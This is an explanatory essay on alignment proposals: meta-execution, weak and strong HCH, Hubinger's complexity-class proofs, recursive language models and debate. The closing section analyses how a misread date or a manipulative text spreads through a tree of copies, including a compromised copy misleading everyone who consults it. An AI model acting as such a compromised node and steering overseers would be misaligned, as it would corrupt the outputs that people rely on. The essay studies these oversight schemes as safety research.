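Weak and strong HCH both answer questions. Meta-execution uses much of the same machinery to run an agent, a system that takes in information, remembers things and acts. Christiano starts with an agent A that competently pursues some set of values. He wants to combine many copies of A into a new agent, Meta(A), that has the same values but is more capable and more robust. He calls the gain in capability "capability amplification" and the gain in robustness "security amplification". Each node is a copy of A, which takes the place of H in HCH.

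Christiano describes meta-execution as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". In functional programming, a program computes new values from old ones without changing the old ones. Annotated functional programming adds explanations of the data in ordinary language. For example, a message might describe a list that starts with [x] and continues with [y], so a copy that reads it knows what both pointers are for without following either. Strong HCH contributes pointers to other copies, which a node can consult again later.

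Meta-execution adds a level of indirection to how A could respond to a user's request directly. Copies of A decide how to respond, one small operation at a time, and the whole agent then does what they decide.

### Four operations

As in strong HCH, a message consists of text along with pointers to other messages or to copies of A.

A run starts when an outer program, which is ordinary code, creates a copy of A and gives it the message "What should an agent in state [s] do after receiving input [i]?" The state is everything the whole agent remembers, and the input is whatever has just arrived, such as a request from a user. The copy sees this one line and nothing of what lies behind [s] and [i]. It can then do any of four things:

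- follow a pointer and read the message it leads to
- create a new copy of A and get a pointer to it
- send a message to a copy and see the reply
- reply to whoever asked, which ends its work

After each operation, the copy sees the result and chooses another operation. Any copy that receives a message has the same four options. Round brackets here serve the same purpose as Ought's square brackets, so a copy that receives "Is (the first event in [x]) earlier than [y]?" sees the part in round brackets only as a pointer. A copy sees only a few messages at a time.

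The first copy's reply determines what the whole agent should do. The outer program carries out the action and stores the new state. The next input starts another run with the same opening question, but the pointers refer to new contents. Christiano published code for the scheme, and the code also lets a person play the part of A.

Messages and copies are immutable. A copy that asks A a question q gets back the answer and a pointer to A′, which remembers the exchange. The original A has never seen q, so the copy can ask it the same question in different words to find out whether the wording affected the answer. Christiano assumes that A is a program, which the system can save and duplicate freely.

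Sorting a list likewise produces a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. A new version may need few new messages because it can reuse the unchanged ones. For example, a tree that splits in half at each level and has 1,024 events at the bottom contains 2,047 messages. Correcting the date of one event takes 11 new messages, one for each level from that event to the top, and the old and new trees share the other 2,036.

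### Sorting on a budget

Christiano suggests giving the first copy a budget of something like 10⁹ operations. Viewing an object or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that sends a message and expects a reply must also transfer part of its budget for the recipient to use on the answer, and the recipient may return whatever is left. A copy with nothing left must reply immediately, though it can use an error message to explain the overrun and ask for more. Creating a copy uses no operations under these rules, because it is neither a view nor a message.

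The task of putting 1,024 dated events in order shows how the budget moves. Suppose that the state contains a note about how this user likes lists, and that each copy hands over about half of what it has. T is the first copy, and a, b and c are the copies created along the way. The first eight operations could go like this:

| Step | Copy | Operation | What the copy sees | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
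| 1 | T | Follows [i] | "Put the events on pages 1–1,024 of [file] in date order." | 999,999,999 |
| 2 | T | Follows [s] | "No unfinished work. This user likes lists newest first." | 999,999,998 |
| 3 | T | Creates a copy | [a] | 999,999,998 |
| 4 | T | Sends [a] "Sort pages 1–1,024 of [file], newest first" and 500,000,000 operations | Nothing until [a] replies | 499,999,997 |
| 5 | a | Creates a copy | [b] | 500,000,000 |
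| 6 | a | Sends [b] "Sort pages 1–512 of [file], newest first" and 250,000,000 operations | Nothing until [b] replies | 249,999,999 |
| 7 | b | Creates a copy | [c] | 250,000,000 |
| 8 | b | Sends [c] "Sort pages 1–256 of [file], newest first" and 125,000,000 operations | Nothing until [c] replies | 124,999,999 |

The halving continues until a copy has only page 1 and a budget of about 488,000 operations. That copy uses one operation to read the page, replies with a list of one event and returns the rest of its budget.

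Handing over half the budget works when copies divide up the pages but fails when they merge the results. In a merge, each copy picks one event and passes the remaining work to another copy, so joining two lists of 512 events takes a chain of more than 500 copies. If each copy hands over half its budget, 500 million operations run out in fewer than thirty steps. The copies therefore have to hand over nearly everything. Unused budget comes back, but if a subtree wastes what it was given, the copy that consulted it has only the small reserve it kept. Under Christiano's rules, each copy decides how much to hand over.

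If each merging copy opens both lists and compares the dates itself, the whole sort takes at most about 34,000 operations, far fewer than the budget allows. About 12,000 of these are messages and the rest are views.

### Reading out the reply

At the end, T receives a pointer to the sorted list and replies that the agent should send this list to the user. The outer program has to turn this reply into a string of characters, but it can't interpret English. In Christiano's solution, an agent answers narrower and narrower questions about the reply until the answers are simple enough for code to use.

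The outer program starts by asking, "What string should the agent output?" The answer is another message, so the program requests the string's first character, then the rest of the string, and repeats this to the end. It requests each character's ASCII code, the number that represents the character in a computer. It can read this number one binary digit at a time by asking whether it is zero, whether it is even (which gives the last digit), and what half of it is, rounded down.

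The letter P, for example, has the code 80. Halving 80 repeatedly and rounding down gives 40, 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. Reading the letter takes fifteen yes-or-no answers, seven about whether the number is even and eight about whether it is zero. The question can include an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no", and the program asks again if it gets any other reply.

This takes a lot of work for long outputs. If the sorted list has about thirty characters per event, reading it out takes more than 400,000 yes-or-no answers, over ten times the number of operations needed to sort it.

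The program settles the string first, and then the state the agent should end up in. The answer about the state needs no further questions, because the state is itself a message and the program can store it as it is. The whole agent can therefore remember the sorted list, or the full record of how its copies produced it, without anyone writing out the contents.

### Why nothing is ever overwritten

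Christiano notes that his scheme closely resembles Lisp, a programming language built around functions and lists. Many other designs can also express any computation, but he thinks the choice between them matters when the computation has to preserve the values of the agent that carries it out.

His reason is that nobody can say in general when a program should change its own data. In ordinary programs that overwrite data, each piece of memory has its own expectations about how it may be changed. One list may be a log that should only grow, while another is scratch space that any code may erase. A programmer learns these expectations from the rest of the program, but a copy of A sees only a few messages, so it would have to know them before it started. Since they differ between programs, A would need a single set of expectations that fits every program, and nothing learned later could correct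 it.

People already have a rough idea of what makes a reply to a question or in a conversation accurate and helpful. If copies can never alter an object, that rough idea is enough.

Christiano says he sees no comparably simple approach with any other way of computing, and he invites readers to suggest one, so there may be a better design he hadn't thought of. A rule such as "add to the shared record but never delete" is also short, but a copy following it would still have to judge what belongs in the record for readers it knows nothing about, which is the sort of judgement Christiano wants to avoid.

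The agent as a whole does change over time, because the outer program replaces its state after each input. But this happens in only one place, and it follows from an explicit question about what the new state should be.

### What the indirection adds

The indirection is the hardest part of the formula to define precisely. Donovan, a forum member, asked what it was for and what HCH with annotated functional programming would look like without it. His best guess was that the tree would then start from the specific question someone wants answered, whereas meta-execution starts from the general question of what the agent should do next. In training, the specific question would come from the range of questions that the finished system should answer well.

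The structure of Christiano's code supports this guess. It defines the amplified agent as Meta(HCH(A, n)), where n is the budget. HCH(A, n) answers questions using copies of A, and Meta uses those answers to run an agent. Without Meta, HCH(A, n) answers whatever question it gets.

In the sorting example, a tree without the indirection would start with "Put the events on pages 1–1,024 of [file] in date order." The user's preference for newest first would not affect the result unless someone had added it to the question. With the indirection, the first copy decides what the request means for this user, and could conclude that the agent should ask the user a question before sorting. When the user answers, the state still holds the original request, so the agent can continue. Strong HCH as defined has no memory that lasts from one user request to the next.

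The opening message is a version of the question "What should the machine do?" from Christiano's post on considered judgement, with the machine's memory and latest input attached.

The outer layer also lets Meta(A) take inputs, keep a state and respond, as A does. A builder can therefore replace A with Meta(A), or with a model trained to imitate Meta(A), and apply the scheme again.

Christiano offers the scheme as a whole for both capability amplification and security amplification. Donovan also asked whether HCH and annotated functional programming mainly provide the first and the indirection mainly provides the second, but this division seems too simple. Pointers already let copies work on a text that none of them reads in full, which helps with robustness whatever question the tree starts from. The indirection extends this protection to the first step, where the copy sees only the names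 [s] and [i] and can ask other copies about the user's text before reading any of it. The indirection also adds ability, because the stored state lets the agent build on earlier work.

### Acting and training

A commenter on Christiano's description of meta-execution asked whether it uses amplification to act directly in the world, while iterated amplification uses it to produce training data for another agent. The description does end with the outer program carrying out an action, so a system could run this way all the time, but it would be slow. If each operation took one second and the copies worked one at a time, a single decision with a budget of 10⁹ operations could take nearly 32 years.

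Training works much as in imitative amplification, except that the model learns to produce the action and new state the copies choose, instead of an answer. The trained model then replaces A, and the process repeats with a more capable agent at every node.

In this second use, the size of the tree matters much less, because nobody has to run the full tree. Each copy can give a subtask to the trained model and use its immediate reply. Christiano told Wei Dai, a regular critic of his approach, that the full tree's computation time has no limit and should generally be enormous. He does require that learning the whole set of subtasks not be much harder than learning the original task.

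When the system acts directly, a mistake in the tree carries over into the action. In training, the model can learn the mistake and repeat it in later trees, and it can add its own mistakes where it imitates the tree badly.

### Writing down what a phrase means

Dai doubted that meta-execution could handle skills that people have but can't explain, such as translation. A human translator's knowledge is stored in the connections of the brain, and the translator uses it when reading whole sentences in context. If H sees only small pieces, H can't use much of this knowledge. The best machine translators of the time had learned from pairs of matching sentences. Dai could see only one way for meta-execution to equal them, which was for H to act like a single neuron, imitating the machine translators' neural networks by hand and ignoring what the words meant. He asked for instructions that would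 tell a person in H's place what to do.

Christiano thought that a fairly naive approach to translation would probably work. The system would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, and then turn that into text in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, one copy might ask others whether it is an idiom, or whether a rule of grammar produces it from smaller parts. Others might search a database for sentences with similar constructions and check whether a proposed meaning fits them.

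As an example, he gave the phrase "something you design for the present". A copy could receive the instruction to list plausible meanings for it, and reply with a description in which every part is a pointer to a smaller message. Simplified, his first candidate looks like this, with T and P as placeholders for a thing and a person:

```
[m] = an expression for a thing T, whose use implies [c]
[c] = there is a person P for whom [d] and [e] are true
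[d] = the speaker is addressing P
[e] = P regularly designs T for use at [w]
[w] = the time when P does the designing
```

Another candidate would take "the present" to mean a gift. A copy deciding whether the phrase is about time or gifts can follow the pointers down to [w], and a copy working out who "you" is needs only [d]. H uses their knowledge of English to write and judge these small messages. Written instructions would explain how to represent meanings and what makes a good answer. Christiano wanted to show that a person can do useful work on inputs small enough to be safe.

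Dai asked for one path through a full example and supplied a 20-word sentence about some undisciplined children in a class who couldn't sit still for long. Christiano's method is to try every way of dividing the sentence in two and, for each division, ask what each half could plausibly mean and how plausible each meaning is. The next step is to ask, for every pair of meanings, what the two halves could mean together.

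The sentence can be split in 19 places, and each part can be split again. There are about 1.8 billion ways to split it down to single words, which is why Christiano said that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. But the sentence contains only 210 unbroken runs of words, so caching the possible meanings of each run would remove most of the repetition.

Dai had chosen the sentence for its subtle ambiguity. He had in mind the reading in which the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still, and Christiano wasn't sure that the method would find it. Christiano thought finding it might take a very large database search that turned up this idiomatic use, or a deliberate search through nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the obvious one.

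Dai saw a problem with training on this method, even if it works in principle. To translate this way, the system needs an explicit understanding of linguistics as an intermediate step. Machine learning could already learn to translate, but as far as Dai knew it couldn't learn to apply linguistics. Christiano accepted that iterated amplification has this restriction in general. Without the restriction, he said, the whole problem would be mostly trivial, because one could design an aligned AI inside HCH and delegate the decision to that AI.

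Dai illustrated the objection with the task of predicting a property of a molecule. If H knows quantum mechanics, the subtasks include a quantum simulation, which seems much harder to learn than the prediction. Otherwise, they include inventing quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that the tree only has to find whatever structure an ordinary learning system would use to make the prediction, and doesn't have to do any quantum mechanics. In some cases that structure would be an opaque rule that happens to work, and someone would then need a separate argument that the rule is safe.

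Dai found this inelegant because the builder would have to worry about opaque rules twice, once inside the tree and once when training the model. He suggested training ordinary models on the measurements and letting the overseer consult them. Christiano agreed that the finished scheme was unlikely to handle opaque rules in both places. He said it might end up resembling Dai's suggestion, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two.

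### Finding the node that went wrong

Dai also asked how meta-execution could learn from its mistakes. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how much each of the network's weights contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. A tree of copies has no weights, so if a customer sends back a bad translation, the system needs another way to find the part that failed.

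Another commenter suggested running several versions of a question in parallel. Dai answered that this doesn't help if every copy shares a misconception, for example because the field of linguistics is mistaken about something. The commenter also suggested attaching a message of background knowledge to every task and asking copies to revise it after feedback. In the commenter's example, the system breaks a vase because no copy knows that vases are breakable. After a complaint, copies add this fact to the background knowledge. The next time, a copy looks up the vase, finds the new entry and chooses more careful steps.

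Dai asked how the copies would discover that this was the missing fact. He imagined a sentence with two possible meanings, where one large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is and another does the same for the second. If the system picks the wrong meaning, the fault could lie anywhere in either subtree. A programmer debugging this would check whether each function's result was sensible and trace the ones that weren't. The programmer can do this because they understand the whole sentence, which no copy in the tree does.

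Immutability keeps every message and every version of every copy available to examine. The commenter proposed searching this record by starting from a node whose correct answer is now known, asking how each reply it received would have to change to make its answer better, and then doing the same for the nodes that sent those replies. The search visits each node once, so it takes about as much computation as the original run. Dai objected that the fault might lie in the node itself, or that several different changes might explain the same error. The commenter suggested adjusting everything a little and repeating, as gradient descent does, but admitted that this might be harder when the parts are sentences instead of numbers.

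Christiano didn't expect to use a method of this kind. When something goes wrong, he would add the case to a database of experience, or have the amplified system update a short summary of it, and then rely on whatever process makes decisions from that record. He said the goal is to make fewer errors than a system trained by reinforcement learning would make, given unlimited computing power, and he didn't think the tree had to correct its errors in the same way. The commenter pointed out that this leaves open which decisions should change after a new case, and whether the copies can work that out in a reasonable time.

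Dai asked whether the process that uses the database would have to be able to do scientific research, since it might need linguistic ideas that H had never heard of. Christiano said no, because a system trained by reinforcement learning already has some way of improving from experience, and the tree should use the same one. Dai replied that reinforcement learning works by searching for whatever does well in practice, and that Christiano had called a search for trees that do well "scary business" because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. Christiano answered that some trial and error is unavoidable and that builders should keep it to a minimum. He said that someone who can observe only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit with 20 gates will at some point have to guess and check.

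## What each variant can compute

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, which gives an exact way to compare the versions of HCH. In two posts in July 2020, Evan Hubinger used it to conclude that strong HCH can solve far harder problems than weak HCH. His proofs assume an idealised H and a perfectly trained model. The gap between the versions comes from a limit on how much text each copy of H can handle.

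### Four classes of problem

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within some limit on its resources. The limit usually grows with n, the length of the input.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input length n. Checking whether a list is in date order is one example. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. In a typical PSPACE problem, two players take turns setting switches in a circuit, and one of them wins if a lamp comes on at the end. The problem is to decide whether that player can force a win.

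EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in at most 2ᵏ steps, where k is some fixed power of the input length n. Deciding who can force a win at Go on a board of any size is one of the hardest problems in EXP, according to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), a study of language models that call themselves. R contains every problem that some program can settle in a finite time, however much time and memory it needs. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is outside R, because no program gets every case right.

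P is contained in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXP, and EXP in R. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. Any program that halts must therefore do so within exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P and that R is larger than EXP. Most believe that PSPACE is larger than P and smaller than EXP, but nobody has proved either.

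### Hubinger's test

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger assumes that H can solve exactly the problems in P. The trained model M can become arbitrarily capable, and H can consult it during training. A training scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that guarantees correct answers from any model that is optimal under that strategy. In imitative amplification, a model is optimal if M(q) = H(q, M).

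H's strategy only has to make M's answers correct, and H doesn't need to be able to check them. Requiring such a check makes a large difference in debate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, showed that it reaches PSPACE if both models play perfectly, but noted that it reaches only NP if the judge has to be able to verify the result. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as finding a seating plan that keeps certain guests apart.

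The test also doesn't count the computation M uses. One commenter argued that H's strategy can run in polynomial time only if the time M takes to answer isn't counted, and another, who had questioned this, agreed after talking to Hubinger. M may need exponential time or longer to produce its answers.

A model that simply imitates H, without any recursion, reaches only P. Anything above P therefore comes from letting H consult M.

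### Weak HCH: from PSPACE to EXP

Hubinger's first proof uses the chain of copies that run a Turing machine one step at a time, each passing the whole tape to the next. If the machine uses polynomial memory, its tape is short enough for H to copy in polynomial time. The proof then proceeds by induction on the number of steps left. If the machine is one step from stopping, H sees the result and replies with it. If it is further away, H asks M about the position one step closer, which M answers correctly by the induction hypothesis, and repeats M's answer. M therefore also answers correctly for the starting position, so weak HCH reaches PSPACE.

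A commenter pointed out that weak HCH can do more than Hubinger had claimed. Their sketch uses two kinds of question about a Turing machine's run: "Was the head in position x at time t?" and "Does cell x have value y at time t?" Even if the run is exponentially long, x and t take only polynomially many digits to write. H can answer either kind of question by asking a few others about the previous time step, or directly when t is 0. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and said he was already preparing a similar proof.

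He published it on 22 July 2020. His version counts cells from the head instead of from a fixed point on the tape, and H follows these rules:

- If the question is about the state and the symbol under the head after step i, H asks the same three questions about step i − 1 as before: one for that pair and one for the symbol on each side.
- If the question is about the symbol j cells from the head after step i, H asks for the state and the symbol under the head after step i − 1, works out which way the head moved, and asks for the symbol at the corresponding place.
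- If the question is the original problem, H works out the largest number of steps the machine could need and asks for its state after that many. A machine that has stopped stays in its final state, so the reply shows whether it accepted or rejected.

The published strategy has two errors, which H can fix without asking any further questions. The machine starts on an empty tape, so it never receives its input, but H can read the input from the original problem. When a question concerns the cell the head has just left, H returns the symbol that was there before the machine wrote on it, and should return the symbol the machine wrote instead. Yang and colleagues, who use nearly the same recursion for language models, handle both correctly, so the result stands.

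### What ten steps cost

A short calculation gives the cost of storing nothing between calls. Let S(i) be the number of calls it takes to find the state and the symbol under the head after step i, and C(i) the number it takes to find a symbol elsewhere on the tape. Following Hubinger's rules gives:

S(i) = 1 + S(i−1) + 2C(i−1)

C(i) = 1 + S(i−1) + C(i−1)

The 1 in each line is the call itself. Both counts start at 1, because H can answer questions about step 0 alone.

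| Machine steps | Calls for the state, S | Calls for another cell, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 28 | 20 |
| 5 | 168 | 119 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 9,800 |

Ten steps of the machine therefore take at most 13,859 calls. The true number is a little lower, because H can skip a question whenever the cell it needs was under the head one step earlier. These calls involve at most 121 different questions.

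Each further step multiplies the number of calls by about 2.4, so 100 steps take roughly 4 × 10³⁸ calls. For the hardest problems in EXP, the number of steps is exponential in n, so the size of the tree is doubly exponential. The tree's size doesn't matter in Hubinger's test, because an optimal M gives each answer without working through the tree.

### Strong HCH reaches R

With pointers, H can go back to the simple chain and run it on a tape of any length. The tape becomes two linked lists, one running left from the head and one running right. Each item in a list is a symbol and a pointer to the rest. Suppose that a copy receives this question:

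```
Problem: [p].  State: A.  Head: 1.  Left: [L].  Right: [R].
```

The machine's rules say that in state A, over a 1, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. The copy opens [R] and finds the symbol 1, followed by a pointer [R2] to the cells beyond it. It writes a new message [L2], consisting of the symbol 0 and the pointer [L]. Then it asks a fresh copy:

```
Problem: [p].  State: B.  Head: 1.  Left: [L2].  Right: [R2].
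```

No copy reads more than one cell of the tape beyond the head, so the tape's length no longer matters. The machine can use any amount of memory, and if it eventually stops, the chain returns the right answer. Strong HCH can therefore decide every problem in R. Simulating ten machine steps takes about ten calls in strong HCH and nearly 14,000 in weak HCH.

Hubinger's proof describes the lists as doubly linked, so each item also points back towards the head. Links pointing away from the head are enough, and they suit immutable messages better, because adding an item to a doubly linked list means changing an existing item.

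H's pointers let strong HCH compute anything a computer can, but it can't go beyond R if H always answers the same question in the same way and every chain of questions ends. Under those conditions, an ordinary program could run the whole tree, copy by copy, and report the answer.

Meta-execution uses the same pointers, so with an unlimited budget its copies can also reach R. In practice, the budget limits them. A copy uses two operations to run one step of the machine, one to open a pointer and one to send a question. With Christiano's suggested budget of 10⁹ operations, a single decision can therefore run about 500 million steps if each copy passes on its whole remaining budget. If the copies recomputed the tape, as weak HCH does, the same budget would run out after 22 steps. A longer computation can continue in the next run, because the agent's state can include a pointer to the tape.

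### The gap depends on the message cap

Hubinger's results are lower bounds. He wrote that the schemes on his list could be stronger than his proofs show, but shouldn't be weaker. His proof that weak HCH can reach EXP doesn't rule out that it can go further, so his posts leave open whether strong HCH is more powerful. Two short arguments that aren't part of his proofs help to settle this.

Suppose that message length is capped at a polynomial in the length of the first question, and that H is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to the same question and answers. Then the number of possible questions is at most exponential. For example, with an alphabet of 30 characters and a cap of m characters, there are fewer than 31ᵐ.

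A computer can make a table with one row for each question. It runs H on every question in turn, looking up the answers to H's own questions in the table. If an answer is missing, it leaves the row blank and moves on. It then repeats this for the blank rows until a round fills none. Every earlier round fills at least one row, so for N questions the computer needs at most N rounds and N² runs of H. N is exponential, so N² is too, and filling the table takes exponential time.

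If every chain of questions ends, the row for the first question eventually gets filled in. Weak HCH with a cap can therefore solve only problems in EXP, so Hubinger's lower bound is exact. If H's questions can form a loop, some rows may stay blank, and the argument gives no upper bound.

Without a cap, weak HCH also reaches R, and it needs no pointers. H can use the simple chain and put the whole tape in each question, however long it gets. The machine adds at most one cell to the tape per step, so each question is only slightly longer than the one before. A copy only has to read its question, change a few symbols and write it out again, which takes polynomial time in the length of that question. This works for any machine that halts.

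| | With a polynomial message cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH (text only) | EXP | R |
| Strong HCH (text and pointers) | R | R |

Hubinger's result for weak HCH falls in the left-hand column because of how he measures H's running time. His definition allows questions of any finite length, and he describes H simply as polynomial-time. But his proof compares the size of the tape with the length of the original problem, which has the same effect as capping the length of questions. If he had compared it with the length of the question each copy receives, the same argument would have shown that weak HCH reaches R.

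H can handle only a fixed amount of text, perhaps fifty pages in a day, however large the problem is. This cap widens the difference between the versions. Weak HCH can't accept a question longer than the cap unless someone stores the input where every copy can look things up. In strong HCH, the question can be a pointer, and H needs only a few lines of text to run one step of the machine, so the cap is no obstacle.

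Strong HCH has this advantage only if the cap doesn't count the full address behind each pointer. H can see a short label, such as Ought's #1, while the system tracks what the label refers to. If the addresses had to fit within L bits, there could be only 2ᴸ of them. The machine needs a new address at every step, so it could run for at most 2ᴸ steps, and the simulation would again be limited to exponential time.

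### Language models that call themselves

Yang and colleagues prove similar results for language models, which can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. In their basic recursive model, the model can pause its work and send a text subtask to a fresh copy of itself. The copy returns only its answer, and its reasoning disappears. These are the rules of weak HCH, with a model in place of H.

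If each copy can see S symbols of text, where S is at least the length of the input, recursion can solve any problem that takes up to 2ᶜˢ steps, where c is any constant. A model that writes out all its reasoning in one stretch would need to see exponentially more text to solve the same problems.

There is also a proven upper bound for a broader family of systems, in which ordinary code controls several models and tools and can restart itself on subtasks. If no run holds more than L symbols, and the models and tools stay within similar limits, the system can solve only what a computer can solve in time exponential in L. The argument is close to the table argument for weak HCH. More elaborate control code therefore does not raise this bound.

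The upper bound doesn't apply to strong HCH. It relies on a definition in which every tool is a fixed function from text to text, so the same request always gets the same reply. In strong HCH, a copy can follow a pointer to a stored message, and the reply depends on what was stored there earlier.

The results also show that depth, the number of calls nested inside one another, matters. With a fixed number of levels, recursion does no better than a single model that periodically summarises its own notes, which can solve problems that need about S symbols of memory. Deep recursion can solve problems beyond these.

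Depth matters even more in HCH, because each H works only for polynomial time and can send only polynomially many questions. With a fixed number of levels, the tree has polynomially many nodes, and weak HCH can't get beyond P. If the number of levels grows polynomially with n, weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In the switch game, for example, an H judging a position asks what happens if the next switch goes on and what happens if it goes off, then combines the two replies according to whose turn it is. A game with 20 switches needs 21 levels and about two million nodes. Weak HCH can't go beyond PSPACE at polynomial depth, because a computer can go through the tree one branch at a time and store only the nodes on the current branch. To reach all of EXP, weak HCH may need exponentially many levels.

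Yang and colleagues also tested recursion on trained models. In one test, they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, such as whether five scientists can each decide to join a project or stay out without breaking any of a list of conditions. The model learned to fix one person's decision at a time and call itself on the rest. It got 98 per cent of easy puzzles and 95 per cent of medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which it had never seen in training, it scored 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The highest scores among four larger models were 88, 65 and 53 per cent at the three levels. But those models were only prompted, not trained on the puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from recursion.

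The other test is a fairer comparison. The researchers trained the same small model in three ways to reproduce a solver's search through positions on a 4 × 4 Go board. One version wrote the whole search as a single text, another erased finished reasoning as it went, and the third called itself for each position. They scored a search as correct only if the model predicted every step. The recursive version got 91.8 per cent right, compared with 73.4 per cent for the single text and 71.0 per cent for the erasing version. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive version got 38.5 per cent right, while the others got 1.0 and 5.6 per cent.

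The recursive version never had more than 54 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) in view, while the single text reached 16,356. This matches the saving that the theory predicts, on a small scale. However, the test supplied the correct text up to each step, so an early mistake couldn't affect later ones. In both tests, the models learned to follow a known procedure, as H does in Hubinger's proofs.

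### What the theorems show

Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* debated how far such results apply to real systems. One argued that an optimal model trained by one of these recursive schemes would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do, so nobody can build the optimal model. The commenter concluded that the existing arguments for the schemes' safety, which describe only the optimal model, don't show that a real one would be safe.

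Another commenter replied that P is only a stand-in for what H can do. On that reading, the opening claim is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible. The first commenter pointed out that the post does assume humans can solve every problem in P. The reply was that this can't be literally true, because if people could solve all of P and machines could solve nothing outside it, no machine could do anything a person couldn't.

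P is a poor description of what a person can compute. The same commenter explained that complexity classes limit how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of the problem, while people have limited resources. They said they could solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, though the general problem is probably outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that task is in P.

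They still thought the results were useful, and compared them to a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best solution given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has either, but they would trust an algorithm with such a proof more than one without. Hubinger similarly described the proofs as something like analogies that help people judge how powerful the schemes are in theory. He accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones, but he took this as a reason to look for guarantees that also hold for models short of the optimum, rather than a reason to doubt the schemes.

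The objection weakens claims about safety more than the comparison between weak and strong HCH. Nobody will train a model that answers every problem in EXP. But weak HCH falls behind because a copy can't pass on more text than it can write, and this limit also affects small trees, as sorting 1,024 events shows.

The commenter who defended the analogies also contrasted Hubinger's proofs with the original result about debate, in which the two models home in on the point where they disagree, as people hope they would in a real debate. Hubinger's proofs have H simulate a Turing machine, and the commenter didn't expect any of the schemes to work like that in practice. This is a serious limitation for HCH in particular, because HCH is appealing as a way it might extend a person's judgement, and in these proofs H only looks up a rule and copies symbols, which any careful clerk could do.

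Another commenter observed that a problem can be in P even if nobody knows how to solve it, since the class requires only that a suitable program exists. In an extreme case, a program can ignore its input and print a proof of Fermat's last theorem. It runs in constant time, but someone has to find the proof before they can write the program. Hubinger's test is similar, because it requires only that a working strategy for H exists. His strategies start with a machine that already solves the problem, which H then runs. They don't show that any copy of H could invent the machine, so they don't support Christiano's guess that a limited tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, where nearly all the difficulty is in finding the theory.

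### Judges that nobody can write down

Hubinger models H as an algorithm. A person's judgement is harder to describe, since others can ask for it but can't break it into steps a computer could follow. Later work on debate treats human judgement as a black box.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that some central theorems about checking a powerful but untrustworthy prover become false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. One of these theorems shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof turns the problem into algebra, which is impossible when part of the problem is a person's opinion. If two provers compete, as in debate, the checker can still get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

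Hubinger's simulations still seem to work after this change, because H never has to know how the machine's parts work. Suppose the machine writes a question for a black box on its tape. In weak HCH, H can recover the question by asking for its cells one at a time, pass it to the box and continue from the reply. The table argument for the upper bound also still works if each consultation counts as one step. The only restriction is that the question must be short enough for H to read. This doesn't matter if the box is a person with the same limits as H, who couldn't read a longer question either.

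Researchers have also begun to limit the models' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* studies provers that work in polynomial time, whereas Hubinger's M has unlimited power. Geoffrey Irving describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up the evaluation of a very large computation. In principle, one could do the exponential work of examining every branch instead of letting the debaters choose which one to examine. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the full computation as typically a recursive tree that consults people at its leaves. Running all of it would take too much work, so a protocol such as debate has to skip most of it. The ideal HCH tree is such a computation, with a person at every node.

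Irving distinguishes the judge's work from the debaters' work in a version of debate that uses pointers, a distinction that Hubinger's test obscures. The debaters may have to do unlimited work before they show the judge anything, while the judge's work remains polynomial in the length of the question. He adds that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than it would have done anyway. Reaching R therefore shows how little the judge has to read, but not how much work the rest of the process requires.

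How much computing power the models need is still an open question. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses a newer form of debate in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects this is unavoidable and asks researchers to prove it or find a counterexample.

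## How errors and hostile text travel in each variant

Hubinger's proofs assume an H who never makes mistakes. Real people misread dates, and some texts can mislead or manipulate them. How far the damage spreads depends on what a node can send and who can receive it.

### One misread date

In the file of 1,024 events, the event on page 740 is dated 20 March 1871 and should come 418th. Suppose that in weak HCH the copy reading this page misreads the date as 20 May. Its reply goes up to the node that asked, which has no reason to doubt it, and the top node names page 301, from 9 April, as event 418. The copy that made the mistake is gone, so nobody can ask it to look again.

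For the next question, a fresh copy reads page 740 and gets the date right. But the question is now about the first event after 9 April, so the copy replies "none", and page 740 never enters the list. The error survives only because the person at the top put the previous answer into the next question. Asking "Which event is 418th?" from scratch would have led to new readings and probably the right answer.

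With persistence, each page's copy reads it once and remembers what it saw. The event comes out two months late instead of being lost, and a node that becomes suspicious can ask the same copy to check the page. But persistence is worse when a hostile text has won a copy over, because the copy may mislead everyone who consults it again, whereas in weak HCH it can send only one bad reply. A node that suspects a problem can return to the version of the copy that had not yet read the text, since earlier versions remain available.

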